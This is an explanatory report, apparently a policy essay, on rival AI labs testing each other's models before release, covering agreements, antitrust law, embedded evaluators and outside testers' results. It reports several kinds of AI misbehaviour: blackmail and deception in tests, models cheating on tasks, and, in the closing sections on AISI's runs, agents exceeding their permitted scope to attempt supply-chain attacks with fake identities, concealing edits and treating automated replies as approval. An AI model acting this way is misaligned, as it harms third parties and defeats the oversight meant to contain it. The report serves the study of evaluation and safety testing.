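Anthropic was also somewhat reassured because the public had been using the models for some time, which made major surprises less likely. A company testing a rival's model before release wouldn't have that reassurance.

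### What the companies already knew, and what changed

A rival's test is most valuable if it finds something the developer doesn't know. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had learned from the exchange, but for most of the main findings there are signs that the developer already knew about the problem.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's misuse findings broadly matched work it was already doing to reduce harmful answers. It had previously reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, and it had run its own jailbreak tests, including StrongREJECT, on o3 and o4-mini. So it knew about the weakness in general, but it didn't say whether it knew how readily GPT-4.1 would help someone plan an attack. OpenAI said that GPT-5 resists misuse better, partly because of a new training method. GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the tests ended, so Anthropic's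 results could have had only a small influence on it.

Flattery was even less surprising, because OpenAI had already withdrawn updates that made its models too agreeable, as VentureBeat notes. OpenAI said a major effort to improve further was under way and reported substantial progress with GPT-5.

Anthropic had published its blackmail results for OpenAI's models by 23 June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported them, two months before the exchange became public. The study also covered models from Google, Meta and xAI, none of which took part in the exchange. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can run many behaviour tests on it without a special agreement. An agreement like Musk's would let the competitor run them before release.

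The results most likely to be new to OpenAI came from tests of more unusual behavior, such as models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative or drifting into spiritual talk in long conversations. OpenAI said these tests covered less conventional situations than those it prioritizes. It valued them mainly as a check that its models also behave well in such situations, and announced no changes in response.

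When OpenAI tested Claude, Anthropic already knew at least something about the models' resistance to jailbreaks, because it had run its own StrongREJECT test before release. It's less clear what Anthropic knew about Claude's refusals, which OpenAI recommended it give specific attention. Bowman and colleagues said only that OpenAI's results gave them new evidence on alignment, robustness and following instructions. They didn't respond to the finding that Opus 4 was among the worst models for deception.

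Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on flattery in its next model, Opus 4.1. It had measured both problems in Opus 4 with its own tests during the exchange, so the improvements can't be attributed to OpenAI. It also expected some progress on the concerns OpenAI had raised, but gave no figures.

Neither report contains a clear case of a company learning of a danger from its rival and then fixing it. The clearest benefit was to the companies' testing methods. Anthropic said that working on OpenAI's models had shown it many ways to improve its methods, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own. The absence of such a fix is only weak evidence against testing before release, because a rival that sees a model earlier has more left to find. By the time of the exchange, the developers, outside testers and many customers had all had a chance to find the obvious problems.

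### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, after the tests had ended but before either company had published its results, news broke that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in testing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to "build a competing product or service", as quoted in *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* (Tom's Guide).

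OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models, according to a WIRED report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Some comparisons covered programming and creative writing, while others covered safety, such as how the models respond to requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI defended its use of Claude as normal industry practice for benchmarking and improving safety. It called Anthropic's decision to block its access disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

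Anthropic said it would continue to provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The promise may have kept another exchange possible. It also left Anthropic to decide which of a competitor's requests count as safety work.

That line is hard to draw, because a company that compares a rival's answers about self-harm with its own may be checking the rival's model, improving its own product, or both. The logs that Musk relies on to catch copying wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the two companies disagreed about whether OpenAI's use was legitimate. The companies would have needed a written agreement on what the tester could do with the results.

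Competition had already affected access to Claude that summer. In June, the month the exchange began, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which makes a programming tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* described the companies' cooperation as intriguing, given this dispute. Both still published their reports at the end of August, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its report. The dispute didn't undo the exchange, but the testing was already finished. Under Musk's scheme, a similar dispute could arise during a two-week test, and the developer could end the test by withdrawing access.

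### Later tests

Both companies have since released several generations of newer models, and some of the behaviour that worried Anthropic has become much rarer in tests. *From 8B to Frontier* describes tests of 22 models from nine developers in simulated situations where a model could commit blackmail, espionage or murder. Two newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and three from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) behaved harmfully in no more than 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, reached 100% in the murder scenario.

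OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may really have improved. But Anthropic had been preparing its blackmail test for release to other developers since 2025, so newer models may have learned to recognise such scenarios.

In further work on deception, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that all four models sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. Apollo helped design these tests, so the evidence against Claude and Gemini did not come from a competitor alone.

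Neither company committed to a second exchange in its 2025 report. OpenAI wrote about making future rounds easier and wanted the labs to keep holding one another accountable. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers with less work. Even so, the two companies reportedly returned to the idea in 2026 with a draft agreement.

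## The draft agreement of 2026 and what developers accepted instead

Early in 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic were working to finalise a contract that would let each company test the other's models. The Information made this public on 21 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Both companies declined to comment, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's report on the article, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*.

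The draft agreement would have given OpenAI and Anthropic API access to models the other already sold, and barred each from keeping the other's data. It excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. It therefore left out the main point of Musk's proposal, which is to examine a model while its developer can still hold it back. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so the contract wouldn't have let Anthropic test them beforehand.

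The draft looks more like a repeat of the 2025 exchange, which also covered released models, but with a binding contract. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and then decided which of OpenAI's requests counted as safety work. A contract could have improved on this by defining safety work in advance and giving OpenAI a remedy if Anthropic withdrew access during a test.

The promise not to keep data is harder to assess, because it's unclear what "data" would have covered. If it covered the models' answers, a tester could have kept its scores but not the conversations behind them, leaving outsiders little evidence to check. OpenAI's 2025 report quoted long passages of Claude's reasoning, which a strict rule would have prevented. A rule against training on the answers, with a date for deleting them, would have protected both companies and still let them publish evidence.

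Nobody outside the two companies seems to know whether they signed. According to SBS, The Information's source said it was unclear whether they had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents. Other outlets were more definite but contradict one another. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way in late September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal. Ehsan's evidence was a podcast's news summary, which said this had happened "for unknown reasons".

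None of these versions is well supported. Mint and Rai retold The Information's article, and the podcast also summarised other people's reporting. The Information wrote in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and SBS wrote about the negotiations in the past tense. The talks had probably stopped by September, but it is unclear whether the companies had abandoned the contract, let it lapse or quietly signed it.

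Cross-testing still had supporters. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". According to AzerNEWS, OpenAI was also considering new safety practices for the period before it trains and releases a model, a period the draft left out.

### Why developers don't share unreleased models with competitors

The companies haven't said why the draft excluded unreleased models, but the likely objections are familiar. Most of them have a partial answer.

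A competitor that tests a model before release learns what the model does well, where its safeguards fail and roughly when it will launch. It could then move up its own launch or copy a feature. Ehsan describes the tester as the company best equipped to exploit such information.

Developers worry about losing secrets even when the tester is not a competitor. Reuters reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic feared outside evaluators working on their premises might carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time.

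Similar rules could apply to a competitor's testers. They could work under observation as a clean team that takes no part in their own company's product decisions. The information would also lose much of its value at launch, one or two weeks later. But people who know how to test a frontier model often also know how to improve one. The testers' company would have to keep some of its best staff away from its own models, perhaps for months, and the developer whose model they tested would have to believe that it had done so.

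A tester can also use the answers it collects to train another model, a practice called distillation. This worries developers a good deal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese companies that copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

For ordinary answers, though, early access adds little to the risk. Anyone can buy the same answers once the model is on sale, so a dishonest tester gains a head start of two weeks at most. The developer can also limit the number of requests. A ban on keeping data, like the one in the draft, would let the developer sue for breach of contract over any copying, although copying would be hard to detect because the developer can't inspect its competitor's computers.

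The risk is greater with material that customers never get, such as a model's full reasoning or the answers of a helpful-only version. A two-week limit does not reduce that risk, because the material would still be secret after the launch. The developer could let the competitor's testers read it on a computer at its own offices and take away only their notes.

**Terms of use.** Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI on that basis in 2025. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a company can waive its own terms. The waiver would need to state what the tester may do with the results. If OpenAI learned from testing Claude that a certain kind of training makes a model less likely to deceive users, forbidding OpenAI to use that lesson in its own models would be odd and bad for safety. The companies could allow each other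 to use safety findings freely and forbid the use of anything else.

Musk expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers act on a competitor's warning. Ehsan points out that the same threat gives companies a reason not to join, since a company that stays out never receives a warning that a court could hold against it. He concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary.

Fear of liability is more likely to influence the form of an agreement than to prevent one. Lawyers may, for instance, want the warnings to stay confidential. But developers already let outside evaluators write reports on unreleased models, and those reports can also put a known danger on record. A company that gets a warning, fixes the problem and documents the fix may be better placed in court than one that never looked.

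Musk wants three or four Chinese developers to take part, which is probably the hardest obstacle. The American companies would be giving early access to firms from a country whose developers they accuse of copying. The US government might also object, since it had briefly tried to delay even AISI's access to new models. Export rules could apply too, depending on what the companies share, because weights and technical details are more sensitive than answers sent over a network.

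But the two sides could exchange different things. A Chinese developer that plans to publish its model's weights gives up little by sharing the model early, so it could let American companies test it before release. In return, the Americans could provide tests instead of access to their own models. Chinese companies wouldn't get to test American models, but the open models would be covered. The Chinese companies would need a reason to accept such a one-sided deal, and better tests may not be enough.

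### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. Checking a competitor's model for dangers does neither, but companies that test each other's unreleased products learn things that competitors normally keep secret, and their findings could affect when a product reaches the market.

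In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

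Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited the airline industry as an example of competitors helping one another with safety. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei was asking about limits on how fast companies develop AI, while Lehane was talking about safety work more generally.

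Federal officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption but fairly open to cooperation, according to statements collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep others out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety. He said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

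Two former officials also thought an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or unvetted products.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity by the FTC and the Department of Justice. Under that statement, companies can generally share technical information about attacks and defences without raising concerns under competition law. That assurance doesn't cover sharing prices, costs, customer lists or business plans.

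The legal risk of rival testing would depend on what the companies share or agree to. If Google tells OpenAI that a certain prompt gets OpenAI's new model to explain how to make a nerve agent, that closely resembles a warning about a software flaw. The model's other abilities and its launch date are more sensitive, because competitors could adjust their plans around them. An agreement that no company will release a model until its rivals are satisfied would carry the most legal risk, because it would let competitors decide together when a product goes on sale.

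Musk's proposal avoids that last arrangement, since each developer would still decide for itself about release. The companies could reduce the risk further by following Mondaq's advice to define the project narrowly and share as little commercial information as possible. For example, testers could report a dangerous answer to the developer's safety staff without telling anyone in their own company how good the model was at programming. Mondaq also advises companies to consider whether an arrangement would shut others out, and a scheme limited to the largest labs could hurt smaller ones.

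Some legal uncertainty would remain. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but hadn't issued one when the comment period closed. Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance, which would be sensible for anyone trying Musk's proposal.

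Even a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. In September, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs haven't proved their claims in court, as Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* notes, and the suit is about a slowdown, not testing. But it shows that plaintiffs can quote executives' public endorsements of each other's safety plans in a lawsuit.

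Congress could settle part of the question. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Someone familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal, which carried Bloomberg's report, said any such proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026. The exemption would suit warnings about a dangerous model well, but it isn't clear that it would cover giving a competitor the model itself.

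Competition law gives companies good reason to draft a testing agreement carefully, but it doesn't seem to rule one out. In Mondaq's reading, American enforcers currently accept joint testing that is reasonably necessary for safety. Developers probably care more about secrecy, and the arrangements they've accepted mostly keep unreleased models away from competitors.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

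Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, exchange warnings that can partly replace testing by rivals. Suppose Anthropic discovers a way of wording requests that gets past Claude's safeguards. It can describe the method to OpenAI, whose staff can try it that afternoon on their own unreleased model without giving Anthropic access to the model.

But sharing warnings works only for dangers somebody has already found. It won't reveal a problem unique to the new model, because no other company has had a chance to look for it. The developer also runs the test and judges the result itself, so the Forum doesn't address Musk's complaint that students are grading their own homework.

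According to 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, one person who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies offered independent evaluators far more than the API access in their draft agreement. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read internal test results and ask the engineers what went wrong.

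Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had not yet decided what evaluators would be allowed to see or how they would report their findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Within weeks, a dispute arose over evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

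Anthropic denied that the description applied to all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but would remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

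Anthropic's rule for new firms is more worrying than OpenAI's. New evaluators have especially little bargaining power and a strong need to please the client, so they are badly placed to resist unwelcome edits. Under OpenAI's rule, readers at least learn that something is missing. But OpenAI still decides what counts as confidential, and facts that readers need to judge a danger can also be trade secrets. For example, an evaluator may want to explain that a new training method makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes, while the developer wants to keep the method secret.

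METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A tester with a fixed week or two might have had to finish without those transcripts.

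OpenAI then removed nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced them. This suggests that evaluators can hold back even when no contract requires it.

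Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for their privileged access. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators, such as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

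A rival developer would be less vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because it doesn't need the tested company's business. But it would have competitive reasons for what it chose to say. A developer that worries about Faculty's staff carrying secrets to a competitor is also unlikely to give that competitor the same access.

Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to outside review. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how to carry it out. At a later meeting with members of the administration's AI task force, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim to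 have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

The companies at that meeting included SpaceX, which owns xAI, as well as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's company has therefore accepted an outside auditor, but his rivals have not accepted his plan for testing one another's models. An auditor may do much less than a tester, since it could check that a company followed its own procedures without trying to make the model do anything dangerous.

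### A joint standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on an organisation that would set safety standards for the most capable models. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It said the idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. The three companies had held several working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

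The details are less certain because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies tentatively planned to call the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, an important part of Hassabis's plan, but went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the government plan.

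The body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. It would also work out how the labs should carry out their existing promises. Common rules could fix some of the problems with testing by rivals, such as the unequal settings in the 2025 exchange and the lack of a shared definition of a serious danger.

The founders hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources to keep up, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. It wasn't clear how the two organisations would divide the work. Hassabis had written that a body like this would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. If it got that money, developers could show an unreleased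 model to one specialist organisation instead of seven or eight competitors.

But the organisation would still depend on the companies it was checking, and it had no announced enforcement powers. OpenAI's position on international standards suggests what the company would accept. In September it called for shared benchmarks to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and for common ways of classifying and reporting incidents. It also said such standards shouldn't automatically become a licence requirement or compulsory approval before release, according to Rai. OpenAI wasn't offering to let a standards body block its launches, though governments could decide to make the standards binding.

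The body was not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, though it could do so later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would have little say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies setting them.

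The concern is reasonable, even though competitors outside the founding group have an obvious interest in raising it. A standard that requires months of expensive testing would cost Google little and could keep a small company out of the market. The founders could reduce that risk by giving smaller developers seats on the body and by scaling the required tests to what a model can do. The founders' candidates for the body's senior posts included people from outside the three companies, such as the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

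## What outside testers have found in days or weeks

Independent evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a new model before its release. Musk would give rivals one or two weeks, so these evaluators' results are a good guide to what rivals could find.

Many developers don't publish how long their testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the public figures, mostly from the reports developers release with their models. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table combines those figures with the testers' results. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

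| Model | Outside tester | Time and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Various experts | OpenAI began recruiting them about seven months before launch | General feedback and attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's | A report noting that METR had "only three weeks" |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks, with the model's reasoning | Time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and many cases of cheating |
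| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks, two checkpoints, with reasoning | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and low risk from the two dangers METR studied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before launch | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio (biology) and AISI (cyberattacks) | SecureBio had eight days and two checkpoints | In AISI's tests, a complete 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts |
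| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and reasoning | No reliable time horizon, because the model cheated so often |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Version from before release, cyber filters off | Unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | AISI | Version from before release, cyber safeguards off | Broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs |

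Test periods haven't shrunk steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then about three weeks with GPT-5. But the shortest period on miclchen's list, the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, is recent.

Apollo received two checkpoints of the same model, on 24 and 26 January 2026, before the launch on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. AISI, by contrast, keeps 95 narrow cyber tasks ready, at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

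The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. That is four weeks, or two to four times as long as Musk proposes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks developers' safety practices, Google reported that its longest outside test of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five weeks. Musk's company, xAI, reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, which is more than twice as long as he would give rivals. xAI said the testers, whom it didn't name, had access to a helpful-only version of the model.

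### METR's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results.

During those weeks METR used an AI model to read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and adds that METR caught many cases of cheating with the same check. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about things that could make the results misleading. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said wider access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

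METR published a fuller log of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released that November. METR says the test took two weeks, though the log covers only 11 days.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sends OpenAI its checklist |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint |
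| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions on the checklist |
| 11 | METR learns that the second checkpoint counts as the final one |
| 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

A rival given one week would have run out of time on 10 November, before learning which checkpoint was final. Given two weeks, it would have learned of the bug on the ninth day. METR could recover because most of its tests run automatically, and the main results in its published report all date from after it was told about the bug.

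The version with visible reasoning also came without a guarantee that OpenAI wouldn't store METR's requests. A rival that wanted to keep its test questions secret might refuse that condition.

METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in programming, for which it had estimates of how long a person would take. It then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeded half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate was only 25 minutes lower. The comparison is somewhat informative despite this wide range, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike.

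METR found seven tasks that seemed to fail the new model unfairly. Leaving them out raised its time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but also raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion, so METR's view of the new model didn't change.

METR mainly wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous over the next six months. It considered two dangers: an AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and one that can keep itself running without human control. It calculated from past trends a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its standard method gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which is within the worst case but unreliable.

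Rivals could copy this approach by testing a competitor's released models in advance, if its terms of use allow it, to establish a trend. They would then need the two weeks only to test the newest model and check whether it departs from that trend.

However, METR didn't assess the model's alignment or its ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it couldn't verify, including one that the company hadn't directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI gave METR confidential information to support the six-month forecast, and would probably be less willing to give that information to Google or xAI.

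### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

AISI made one of its most important findings in a test designed for something else. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, its staff were comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an existing one. They ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. The models could use the open internet to download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

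On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

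Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. In 10 runs, they found 19 actions outside the permitted task, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install or build on. It researched the software's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm,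 but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

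The results also give a rough idea of how many runs a tester needs. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If those were the true rates and every run were independent, a rival that ran each model ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour in Mythos 5, but only a 25% chance of seeing it in Sol. It would need about 80 runs of Sol for a 90% chance. These figures are rough, because Sol's rate rests on a single bad run and the Mythos 5 agents influenced one another. But a rival could easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of 35, and millions of customers would soon find it.

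AISI wasn't looking for this behaviour and had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. METR had published its own evaluation of Sol a month earlier. On 4 August, the day AISI announced its findings, a second outside tester also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

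Explaining the behaviour took much longer than finding it. On 23 October, nearly three months after the alert, AISI published its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack.

### Looking for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra

Once AISI knew that a model might attack outsiders to complete a task, it could test the next one for that behaviour. It built a simulation in which the agent seemed to have internet access but couldn't reach any real system. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's public release, again with the cyber filters off.

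Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, while Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were within the task, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

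OpenAI reported that in its own tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra was the safer model in OpenAI's test but the more dangerous one in AISI's. Both results can be true, because the two organisations put the models in different situations. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have thought the problem was solved. This is probably the best evidence that a second tester with its own methods can add useful information before a release, even when the developer has tested for the same general fault.

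OpenAI still released Astra after this finding, on 3 September. It described the outside results in its safety report but not in the launch announcement. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. It also warned that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

AISI developed and ran the new test in about five weeks or less, since at most 37 days passed between the alert in July and the publication of OpenAI's report. That is fast, but five weeks is still more than twice the two weeks Musk would allow. A rival given the finished test would need only the time to run it, so companies could do a good deal in two weeks if they shared tests based on past incidents. AISI believes this method could be greatly expanded, but says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved problem.

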